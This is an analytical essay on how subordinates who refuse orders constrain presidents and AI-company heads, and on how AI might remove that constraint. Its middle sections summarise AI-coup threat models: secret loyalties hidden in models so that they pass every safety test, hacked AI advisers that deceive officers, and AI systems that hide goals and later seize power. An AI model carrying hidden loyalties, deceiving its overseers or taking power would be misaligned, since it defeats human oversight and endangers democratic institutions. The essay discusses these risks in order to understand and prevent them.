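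In the insurrection case, the judges reasoned that trying to paralyse the Assembly by force, even temporarily, was an attempt to subvert the constitution. KBS World's *Yoon Sentenced to Life in Prison for Spearheading Insurrection* reports that the judges also sentenced Yoon's defence minister to 30 years and the head of the national police to 12, but acquitted two other officials for lack of evidence. Yoon maintains that he used his presidential powers lawfully. UA.News' *Yoon Suk Yeol appeals life sentence* reports that prosecutors have asked the appeal court for the death penalty.

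In the drone case, prosecutors said Yoon had ordered the flights in October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. The appeal court shortened his sentence but called the plan highly reprehensible, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026).

One charge in the obstruction case concerned Yoon's order to his aides to give foreign reporters a false account of martial law. The trial judges acquitted him on this charge because they thought his aides had no legal ground for refusing. The appeal judges convicted him. The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal* summarises their view that officials have a duty to act lawfully and need not follow unlawful instructions. This ruling may matter more to future officials than to Yoon, because an aide who receives such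 an order can expect his colleagues to know about the ruling.

Russia's parliament had a similar confrontation with its president in 1993 and lost. Boris Yeltsin dissolved it by decree in September, though the constitution gave him no power to do so. The Constitutional Court ruled against him, and parliament voted to remove him and swore in his vice president. In early October armed supporters of parliament attacked Moscow's television centre. The army's commanders had hesitated, but the next day their tanks shelled the parliament building. Special forces had declined to storm the same building for the coup plotters of 1991. Yeltsin stayed in office for six more years. Both Russia's and South Korea's parliaments had the law on their side on paper, and the main difference was what the soldiers did.

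### Does the prospect of prison make rulers cling to office?

A ruler who expects to go to prison after leaving office has a strong reason to stay. Invented numbers help to show when this matters. Suppose a president has taken bribes and has just lost an election. Holding on to power would be a gain of 5 for him, prison for the bribes a loss of 10, and prison for a failed coup a further loss of 10. A coup has a 50% chance of succeeding, and if it does, nobody will punish him for anything.

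If he leaves quietly, he loses 10. If he attempts the coup, he has an even chance of gaining 5 or losing 20, an average loss of 7.5, so he attempts it. An honest president in the same position would lose nothing by leaving and an average of 2.5 by attempting a coup, so he would leave. The objection is therefore sound as far as it goes, because the threat of prosecution for the bribes leads the first president to attempt a coup.

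This is a poor argument for a general immunity, however. If nobody could prosecute the president for the bribes or the coup, he would lose nothing by leaving but gain 2.5 on average by attempting the coup, so he would still attempt it. An amnesty for the bribes alone, on condition that he leaves, works much better, because he then loses nothing by going and 7.5 on average by staying. Lowering the coup's chance of success below 40 percent would also persuade him to leave, without any amnesty. South Korea's constitution has this roughly right, since it postpones most charges against a president but not a charge of insurrection. The American ruling makes no exception for insurrection.

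Some evidence from dictatorships supports both sides. In *The Justice Dilemma* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Krcmaric examined how rulers' behavior changed after British police arrested Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet in London in 1998. Because exile no longer looked safe, rulers responsible for atrocities became less willing to flee abroad and fought longer civil wars. But the prospect of prosecution also deterred some rulers from committing atrocities. It is unclear how far this applies to elected presidents, who mostly face domestic courts and less serious charges.

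Yoon's case raises doubts about deterrence. He made his name as a prosecutor partly by helping to investigate Park Geun-hye, a former president whom the courts sent to prison, so he knew the risk as well as anyone. But he may also have known that later governments pardoned all four convicted presidents and that none served five years.

### Impeachment as a party weapon

Many people also worry that legislators will use impeachment against presidents who have done nothing very wrong. Members of the US Congress have introduced impeachment resolutions against almost every president since Nixon. They risk little, because they can take credit for the charge while knowing that the Senate will never convict. Elsewhere such charges have sometimes succeeded, as when Paraguay's Congress removed Fernando Lugo in 2012 and Brazil's removed Dilma Rousseff in 2016. Both were very unpopular, and there was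 little evidence that either had committed a serious crime.

Nine countries removed a president by impeachment between 1990 and 2017, and Brazil did so twice. Two years after each of the ten removals, the country still counted as a full democracy on a standard index, and in six cases its score was the same as before. This is only weak evidence that impeachment is harmless, because a country needs a fairly healthy legislature to remove a president. Courts can also stop a weak case. In 2004 South Korea's National Assembly impeached President Roh Moo-hyun, but the Constitutional Court reinstated him because his violations of the law were not serious enough to justify removal.

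The opposite failure is more worrying for anyone who wants rulers to obey the law, because a president who breaks it has little to fear from impeachment if a third of the Senate stays loyal. Presidents have usually fallen when they were unpopular and had lost control of the legislature, whether or not they had committed crimes. Clinton stayed popular during his trial, and no Democratic senator voted to convict him. Impeachment therefore resembles the elections that Schauer described, in which voters punish officials more reliably for failure than for illegality.

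### When these procedures have worked

Peru's Congress twice used the same procedure against President Alberto Fujimori. In April 1992 he closed Congress with the army's support. Its members met anyway and voted to remove him, but he and the soldiers ignored them. He was popular at the time, and he governed for eight more years.

In September 2000 a television channel broadcast a video of Fujimori's intelligence chief bribing an opposition congressman. Members of Fujimori's party deserted him, and he lost his majority in Congress. He flew to Japan and faxed his resignation, but Congress rejected it and voted to remove him instead. This time officials and soldiers took their orders from his successor. Chile later extradited him, and in 2009 a Peruvian court sentenced him to 25 years for killings and kidnappings by an army death squad.

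By 2000 his accusers had evidence that he could not suppress and enough votes from his former supporters. The army no longer backed him, and the prosecutors who later charged him did not answer to him. Yoon's accusers had much the same advantages, but they also had to get past his guards. In the American cases since Nixon, the accusers had evidence and a majority in the House, but never enough senators from the president's own party. A criminal trial after a president leaves office does not need those senators' votes, but it needs a government willing to prosecute and, in the United States, now also a crime that falls outside his immunity.

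## What changes when AI replaces the people who carry out orders

President Yoon's martial law failed partly because he had to rely on people to carry out his orders. Some of the soldiers he sent did less than he asked, which gave the National Assembly time to vote to lift martial law.

If President Yoon had sent obedient machines to South Korea's National Assembly instead of soldiers, it would probably never have voted to lift martial law, even though the constitution and the penalties for insurrection would have been the same. The central worry about AI and rulers who have no superior is that subordinates who refuse orders have limited such rulers, and replacing those subordinates with obedient machines would remove the limit. There is fairly good historical evidence that refusal has limited rulers. Whether machines could remove that limit depends on how much of the subordinates' work they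 can take over and whose orders they follow.

### Who might attempt it, and how

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar say they think the people most likely to attempt such a coup are heads of AI projects, heads of state and military officials, who already control a company's models, a government or part of an army. They have in mind AI that beats the best human experts at work such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. The systems of April 2025 were well short of that. They describe three risk factors: AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to powerful AI capabilities.

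An AI workforce could become loyal to one leader without anybody planning a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers because a rival power is threatening it. The head of state points out that he is commander in chief, so the developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders. Nobody decides which should come first when the two conflict. This causes no harm until he orders the robots to do something illegal, and by then they have replaced the human soldiers who might have refused.

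A coup plotter may not need most of the army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers in a coup mainly want to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore seize a radio station and announce that they have already won. If no unit contradicts them, every unit concludes that the others have joined the coup. Davidson thinks a plotter could succeed with 10 percent of an automated army if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Robots designed to stand aside whenever the law is unclear could therefore help a coup succeed, even though that design looks cautious.

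A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve one person's or group's interests. The head of an AI company is best placed to insert one. He could tell the AI systems that do the company's research to build the loyalty into the next generation of models, which could then pass it on to their successors. If an army later used those models to develop its drones, the drones could pass every safety test and still obey him when he called on them. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it, though Forethought considered the deception in 2025 systems basic and easy to discover. Inserting a loyalty also took a lot of technical work, so colleagues would probably have noticed, but fewer people will be there to notice as AI takes over the research.

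Exclusive access to advanced AI matters even if no army has bought robots. Companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they are likely to hold back the most dangerous capabilities longest. Security rules may shut out ordinary employees while the chief executive keeps full access. The chief executive could then have AI systems design weapons and run automated factories to make them, without the thousands of workers who would make a private army impossible to hide. If an army does rely on robots, the chief executive could hack them, disabling some and commanding the rest. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack, unlike other attacks on an army, can give the attacker control of the army.

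A president with exclusive access to advanced AI could use it to seize power without weapons. AI strategists could look for loopholes in the constitution, choose which opponents to prosecute and draft the case for emergency powers, while his rivals had only weaker systems. Davidson calls this an executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on his power one by one. He thinks established democracies are much better protected against military coups than against executive ones, and gives Venezuela as the clearest example of an executive coup from start to finish.

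### Adding machines to the officials' model

The simplified model of officials who hold back effort shows why a ruler might not have to replace many of them. Dragu and Polborn did not consider machines, but their reasoning is easy to extend to them. In the earlier example, a lawful policy was worth 1 to the ruler and an illegal policy was worth 2E, where E was the officials' average effort.

Now suppose that obedient systems do a share a of the work, always at full effort, and officials do the rest with effort e. Average effort is then

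E = a + (1 − a)e.

An official's best choice is still e = 1 / (1 + 6.25(1 − E)²), because he still fears a penalty only if the ruler falls. Replacing 1 − E with (1 − a)(1 − e) leaves two possibilities. Either officials work at full effort, or

e(1 − e) = 0.16 / (1 − a)².

When a is zero, this gives the earlier answers of 0.2 and 0.8. The lower answer restrains the ruler, and the table shows how it changes as a rises.

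| Machines' share of the work | Officials' effort | Average effort | Chance that the ruler falls | Illegal policy's value to the ruler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 64% | 0.40 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 43% | 0.69 |
| 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.50 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 16% | 1.20 |
| Above 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 2.00 |

When a tenth of the work is automated, the illegal policy is worth 0.69 to the ruler and the lawful one is worth 1, so he still obeys the law. Above about 18 percent, he does better by breaking it, even though officials withhold some effort. Above 20 percent, they stop withholding effort. Since e(1 − e) can never exceed 0.25, the equation has no solution and full effort is the only outcome left. The machines have made the ruler so secure that officials no longer expect him to fall, so they have nothing to fear from obeying him.

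Much of the damage comes from how officials react to the machines. If they had kept putting in 0.2 however much was automated, the ruler would have had to automate 37.5 percent of the work before he gained from acting illegally. He needs to automate only about half that, because each machine also makes the remaining officials more willing to comply.

Heavier penalties on officials help up to a point. With the penalty figure at 6.25, the ruler gains from acting illegally once machines do 18 percent of the work. Raising the figure to 25 moves that threshold to about 42 percent. But once machines do more than half the work, no penalty on officials can restrain this ruler, because the illegal policy is worth more than 1 to him even if every official stops working.

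These numbers illustrate a mechanism and are not estimates for any real state. The model assumes that the machines obey every order, though developers could try to prevent this. It also treats all work as interchangeable. If no machine can do some essential job, the people who do it can still stop everything, however much of the other work the ruler has automated. But a ruler who wanted to break the law would first automate the jobs where he expected refusals, and automating a small share of the work might then be enough.

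### What states and companies had automated by late 2026

Armies are using far more robots than they were two years ago, but people still control most of them. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month* reports more than 25,000 Ukrainian ground-robot missions in August 2026. Kottasová, Tarasova-Markina and Butenko (2026), in *‘Robots don’t bleed’*, describe two Russian soldiers surrendering to robots and drones with no Ukrainian infantry present. A pilot miles away was controlling the machines, and he could have refused. The commander of the unit responsible said the goal for 2026 was to replace a third of the infantry. Most missions are for supply or evacuation, which Farr (2026), in *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second*, puts at about 19 of every 20 tasks in the units that use robots most.

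In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing military targets, but did not tell the public about the change. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". At present, a human initiates them. The text adds that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision.

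The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon’s $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare* reports that the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group started with $225 million and that the request for 2027 was $54.6 billion. In October 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, was still seeking roughly $50 billion from Congress to move from buying thousands of autonomous systems to fielding hundreds of thousands and eventually millions. ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production* adds that if Congress refuses, the department may give up some expensive conventional weapons to keep paying for drones. Hegseth also wants a separate Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that this requires legislation. The team preparing the command has already set near-term deadlines, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon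 memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

It would be hard to work out any army's share a from such reports. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, observes that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. A drone that steers itself to a target a soldier has chosen counts as autonomous under some definitions, but the soldier can still refuse.

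Replacing office workers matters too, because people who handle secret files sometimes disclose them. Daniel Ellsberg did so in 1971, when he gave newspapers the Pentagon's own history of the Vietnam War. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) describes a trial in which AI will help manage the classification of military secrets. An AI system that handles such files will not disclose them unless somebody has designed it to.

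AI companies have probably automated more of their own work than any government has, but they still need researchers. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan report in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that AI does much better on tasks with a checkable answer than on open-ended ones. In their first tests, AI agents could not yet carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. So a chief executive who wanted to insert a secret loyalty into an AI model in 2026 would still have had skilled people around him who might find out.

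None of this suggests that any ruler could have done without human soldiers in 2026. But governments are spending heavily on machines so that they need fewer soldiers, and they have not yet settled whose orders the machines should follow in a constitutional crisis.

### Institutions change slowly

Many people who take AI seriously doubt that it could replace officials quickly. Kapoor and his co-authors expect AI to keep improving fast, but they think it will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier statement of this position, predicted that the largest effects would take decades and that people and organisations would remain in control. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, deny that even human-level AI promises a "truly post-human bureaucracy". They regard language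 models as a new way of organising relations among people, comparable to markets and bureaucracies. On that view, an automated ministry would still employ many people who could object.

This is a good reason to doubt that a whole state could automate itself in a year or two. It is less reassuring about coups, because some past coups needed only a few battalions. A war could also make armies automate faster. And a company can change more quickly than a civil service, because its chief executive can replace a team of engineers with AI agents without a vote.

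The objection also overlooks that some employers are much more eager than others to replace the people who slow things down. A president who expects his officials to refuse illegal orders has a strong motive to replace them, whereas a hospital that is slow to adopt AI doesn't particularly want to get rid of its doctors. The president will push automation hardest in the offices where officials' hesitation protects everyone else.

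If change takes decades, there will be more time to decide whom the machines should obey. That time is useful only if someone decides before armies buy the machines, because an army that has retired its infantry cannot easily bring it back.

### Rivals may have the same AI

Exclusive access to the most capable AI may not last. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to stay widely available, and the best downloadable models are only months behind the best commercial ones. A parliament, a newspaper or an opposition party with comparable AI could look for the same loopholes as the president's strategists and warn people about them. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to seize a country if everyone had the same capabilities.

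A lead of a few months may still give one group a large advantage. If AI research speeds up because AI does the research, a model that is six months old could be much weaker than the newest one. Two groups with identical models can also be very unequal, because the one with more data centres can run far more copies.

Governments and companies can also withdraw access quickly. In 2026 Anthropic at first limited its Mythos model to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Later that year, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from its two most capable models. Within hours Anthropic had disabled both models for every customer. The company and the government may each have had good reasons, but customers who relied on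 those models to keep up with others would have lost them the same day.

Even permanent, equal access to AI would not change whose orders the machines already in service follow. An opposition party with an excellent AI adviser would still have no way to stop robots that take orders from the president.

### Robots still need soldiers

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that robots still need soldiers. Kirichenko (2026), in *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026*, argues that robots cannot replace infantry. In his best example of what they can do, a robot with a machine gun held a front-line position for 45 days, but people had to maintain and reload it every 48 hours. Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert whom Kottasová and colleagues interviewed, thinks ground robots would struggle to hold territory, as tanks do without infantry. A ruler with a robot army would therefore still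 depend on mechanics and infantry, and either group could refuse to obey.

But holding a trench against the Russian army is much harder than holding a parliament building for a day or two while the rest of the country works out who is winning. Yoon needed to keep 300 unarmed politicians out of one room. Machines that would be useless in a long war might have managed that, and by the time the mechanics could have refused to service them, the vote would already have been prevented.

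Human soldiers can stop such a coup if they act together. Davidson agrees that a plotter with a third of an army would lose to the other two-thirds if they knew they were all on the same side. A plotter would therefore try to keep them from finding out. In another of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for advice, and the plotters hack it. The hacked system then tells every officer at once that the armed forces already support the coup. The army still has all its human soldiers, but each believes he would be resisting alone. The students in Cason and Mui's experiments resisted more when they could talk privately. Soldiers would also need a way to talk privately, without using the AI system.

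### The machines may not stay loyal

A group that relies on AI to seize power may lose that power to the AI. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense, because AI systems lack honour, commitment and willingness to make sacrifices. Authoritarian governments that rely on these systems will be unable to predict or punish them. AI would make such governments less secure in the long run, particularly if it also leaves them with many redundant and resentful citizens.

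Forethought accepts much of this. A coup that relied on AI systems with hidden goals of their own might succeed only until the systems took power for themselves. That gives plotters a reason to hesitate, but the old government would be gone in either case. The risk also may not deter many plotters. A president who expects prison if he leaves office may take a risk that a more secure one would refuse, and systems that hide their goals well will look safe to him. He also needs the systems only to obey him for long enough, and rulers have seldom been able to count on more than that from their generals.

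AI gives human accomplices more reason to hesitate. In Myerson's model, captains fight for a leader because they can depose him if he cheats them. A leader with enough obedient machines can cheat them safely, and Forethought points out that he could eventually replace even his closest allies. An officer or engineer asked to help a plotter should therefore expect to become unnecessary soon afterwards. His position is strongest while the plotter still needs him, which gives him a selfish reason to refuse then.

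### Citizens a government can do without

Citizens could also lose influence over their rulers without a coup. Governments have usually needed people to pay taxes, work and fight. Britain gave the vote to almost every adult man in 1918, after conscripting millions of them, and politicians at the time linked the two. If AI does most of the work and machines do most of the fighting, governments will need their citizens less and may listen to them less.

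Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", the tendency of governments that get their revenue from oil or minerals to become less accountable to their people. Suppose a government raises 90% of its revenue from workers and 10% from AI companies. A strike that halves what workers pay costs it 45% of its revenue. If it instead raises 10% from workers and 90% from AI companies, the same strike costs it only 5%, and it can wait for the strikers to give up. The people who run the AI companies gain the leverage that the workers lost.

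The comparison with oil also suggests a limit to the argument. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. Pensioners do little paid work and don't fight in wars, but politicians court them because they vote. Economic usefulness is therefore only one source of citizens' power, and people may keep their influence without it if their votes are secure. But votes are secure only if officials count them honestly and soldiers refuse to keep a losing president in office. If machines replace those officials and soldiers, pensioners' influence depends on whose orders the machines follow.

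Cheap AI labour could also let a government do more to its citizens without breaking the law. Most states have rules they enforce only occasionally because they lack the staff. With enough AI systems, a government could search every opponent's tax returns and permits for small violations while leaving its supporters alone. This does not require very advanced technology. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a comparison of AI systems under different kinds of government, found that the features that help authoritarian rule, such as pooling large amounts of personal data and relying too heavily on automation, are not limited to accurate or advanced systems. It also found these features in democracies.

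A gradual loss of influence is harder to resist than a coup in one respect. When Yoon declared martial law on television at night, everybody knew it was the moment to act and that everybody else knew it too. There is no such moment when a ministry automates one more office. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes the concentration of power and the loss of people's economic relevance as systemic risks, which can arise without any AI system misbehaving or anyone intending them.

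*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) cautions that handing work to machines does not by itself mean losing control, because people may keep the right to decide, the ability to replace the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only when there is no realistic way to reverse it. A tax office that uses AI but keeps enough trained inspectors to run without it can still switch the system off. Once those inspectors have retired, the minister may still have the legal right to switch it off, but there will be nobody to do the work.

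## Removing the head of an AI company

OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. Their legal right to do so was undisputed, but he had his job back by the following Wednesday. In law, the head of a company is much easier to remove than a president, because the directors don't have to prove a crime or find a two-thirds majority. But he may still keep his job if he holds enough votes to choose the directors himself, or if employees refuse to work without him.

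### How a founder keeps control

A simple majority of a company's directors can normally dismiss the chief executive without giving a reason, and if he disputes the vote, a court can rule on who holds the office. Shareholders usually elect the directors with one vote per share, so a chief executive who loses investors' confidence will eventually face a board that wants to remove him.

Founders can avoid this by keeping shares with extra votes. Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns ten of them, with ten votes each, and the public owns ninety, with one vote each. He has 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53 percent, although he owns only 10 percent of the company. In general, a founder who owns a fraction e of the shares, with k votes each, has this fraction of the votes:

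ke / (ke + 1 − e).

If the head of an AI company holds shares with k votes each and all other shares have one vote, he has more than half the votes whenever he owns more than 1/(k + 1) of the equity. With ten-vote shares he needs just over 9 percent of the equity, and with twenty-vote shares just under 5 percent.

New shares can erode such a majority. If the company in the example sells another 20 shares with one vote each, the founder has 100 votes out of 210 and no longer controls it. Some companies therefore raise money by selling shares with no votes. Lichtenberg reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) that 41 percent of the companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10 percent over the previous 45 years.

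### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to make sure highly capable AI benefits everybody. In 2019 it added a for-profit company that could take investors' money but was controlled by the nonprofit's board. The directors had no duty to make profits for investors, and the company advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by late 2023 but had no seat on the board. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so the six directors chose their own successors. Any four of them could dismiss the chief executive.

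On Friday 17 November 2023, four members of OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no further explanation. They also removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman of the board, and he quit the company the same day. Microsoft heard the news minutes before the public did.

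The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. By Sunday she was trying to bring Altman back, so they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to reinstate Altman. He returned without a seat on the board and agreed to an inquiry. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed.

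TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* attributes the reversal to pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff who held valuable equity. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at roughly $86 billion, and the dismissal put that sale in doubt. Money was probably not their only motive, since many admired Altman and nobody had told them what he had done wrong. The letter also solved their coordination problem by showing each employee how many others had signed, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving.

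The offer also weakened the directors' position. If they had held out, Altman could have built the same kind of AI with the same people at Microsoft, where the directors had no authority over him. Toner argued at the time that letting OpenAI collapse could be consistent with its mission. That might have been true if the work had stopped, but it was about to move to Microsoft.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their authority, and that they had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not worries about product safety or the company's finances. It also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the directors had not expected to destabilise the company. Altman then rejoined the board. In a podcast that May, Toner said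 the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

Sutskever revealed more in October 2025, when he testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, and had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked some of it with the people it concerned. He had expected the staff not to feel strongly either way.

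The directors therefore had the votes and some evidence, but not the support of the people who would have to enforce the result, which a successful impeachment also requires. They kept quiet because, according to Toner, they believed that Altman would do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. But secrecy meant that they could not win over the staff, or even make sure that their own interim chief executive would support them. Any board that suspects its chief executive of deceiving it will face the same choice between keeping its plans secret and building support for them.

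Subordinates who refused orders helped to stop President Yoon in South Korea. At OpenAI, employees who threatened to resign helped the chief executive against the board, which had lawful authority over him, much as the officers at the Curragh defeated an elected government. Employees are free to resign, so the threat was not improper. But such a threat protects whichever side the employees prefer, and people who own shares in a company will often prefer the head who made those shares valuable.

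### OpenAI's foundation since 2025

OpenAI completed a restructuring on 28 October 2025. Its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its owners' profits). According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors the restructuring, only the Foundation can appoint the Group's directors, and it can also remove them. The Group's board can dismiss Altman by majority vote.

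At the time of the restructuring, the Foundation owned only 26 percent of the Group's equity, so its control depends on a special class of voting shares. An agreement that the California Department of Justice (2025) signed with OpenAI protects those shares by restricting the company's ability to create other shares that can vote on directors. The final terms require directors to consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, whereas OpenAI's first proposal would at best have had them balance the mission against investors' interests.

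This structure's weakness is that the two boards have mostly the same members. OpenAI's *Our structure* says that every Foundation director also sits on the Group's board except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chairs the Foundation's safety committee and attends the Group's meetings without a vote. A second director was to leave the Group's board within a year. If the Group's directors refused to dismiss Altman, the Foundation could replace them, but that would mean asking nearly the same people, including Altman, to overrule themselves. OpenAI justifies the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The overlap may well prevent another public fight between a board and its company, but it also makes the Foundation less likely to confront the company when it should.

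### Anthropic's trust

Seven people who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They later gave the power to choose most of the company's directors to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust was to elect one of five directors at first and eventually three, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), by the company's outside lawyers. It now elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (The Tech Portal, 2026).

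The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that their power is to elect and remove directors. To remove Amodei, they would have to replace the directors they elect until four of them were willing to vote him out. This would be slower than dismissing him directly and would give him time to find allies. The trust has appointed directors, including Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, in April 2026, but it has never tried to remove Amodei.

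Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, and the listing gave its seven founders a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, however many ordinary shares the company issues. Each founder owns only about 3 percent of the ordinary shares. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that a majority of the seven decides how to use the special share. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is also one of the seven, so even with her vote he needs at least two others to win. The founders use the share to elect the three directors whom the trust does not choose, but those three cannot save him if all four of the trust's directors vote against him.

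The head of Anthropic would be safer if somebody could overrule the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Before the company's listing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently override or even abolish the trust, under terms that Anthropic had not published. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, thezvi concludes that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees, who vote on such matters through a separate class of shares, join them. Anthropic's staff could therefore take part in a formal vote, whereas OpenAI's staff had to threaten to leave to get their way.

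This seriously limits the trust, though there is a case for it. In the original design the trustees elect their own successors, so nobody else could correct them if they became corrupt or foolish. The employees' votes also depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity, so those with the most votes have given up some of the wealth that might otherwise tempt them to protect a profitable but reckless head.

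The balance will shift as the founders leave. Their special share lapses once fewer than three of them have remained in the group for 90 days, but the trust's share has no expiry date. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder to replace the whole board at once.

### Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg is both chairman and chief executive of Meta, and the other shareholders cannot outvote him. PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*, a shareholder proposal to end the company's unequal voting rights, puts his share of the votes at more than 61 percent. Meta (2026) counted about 1.76 billion one-vote shares and 342 million ten-vote shares at its annual meeting in May 2026. Open MIC, a group that helps shareholders press technology companies for changes, reports that Zuckerberg owns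 90 percent of the ten-vote shares, which gives him roughly 3.1 billion votes. All the other shareholders at the meeting had about 2.1 billion votes combined.

Meta's directors could still legally dismiss Zuckerberg, although he could then replace them. At SpaceX, which took over Musk's AI company xAI early in 2026, only the holders of ten-vote shares, not the directors, can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman. He owned 93.6 percent of those shares when the company applied to list, according to investingLive's *SpaceX files for Nasdaq IPO with Musk retaining 85.1% voting control* (2026). Levine, DiNapoli and Frost, officials responsible for large public pension funds in New York and California, objected in their *Letter to SpaceX re* that removing him would require his own vote.

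At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin have together held slightly more than half of the votes in recent years. Neither has a majority alone, and neither runs the company. Page stepped down as chief executive in 2019, and Sundar Pichai took over. Alphabet's chief executive can dismiss the head of Google DeepMind, which builds Google's AI models.

| Company | Who can remove the head | Vote required | Has anyone used the power? |
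|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Group's board, which the Foundation appoints | Majority of directors | Yes, in 2023 under the old structure, but only for five days |
| Anthropic | The board, most of which the trust elects | Majority of directors | No |
| Meta | The board, which Zuckerberg can replace | Majority of directors | No |
| Alphabet | The board, which Page and Brin can replace if they agree | Majority of directors | No |
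| SpaceX | Holders of ten-vote shares, mainly Musk | Majority of those shares | No |

Within their companies, Zuckerberg and Musk are therefore top officials. Altman and Amodei are not, at least on paper.

### Can a board with a safety mission prevail?

People who trust such boards can point out that OpenAI's directors did act, and that poor preparation contributed a lot to their failure. A board with a documented case and a successor the staff respected might have succeeded. Even if directors never dismiss a chief executive, he may consult them more carefully because he knows they can. And Anthropic's trustees, unlike OpenAI's employees in 2023, would lose no money if the chief executive were dismissed.

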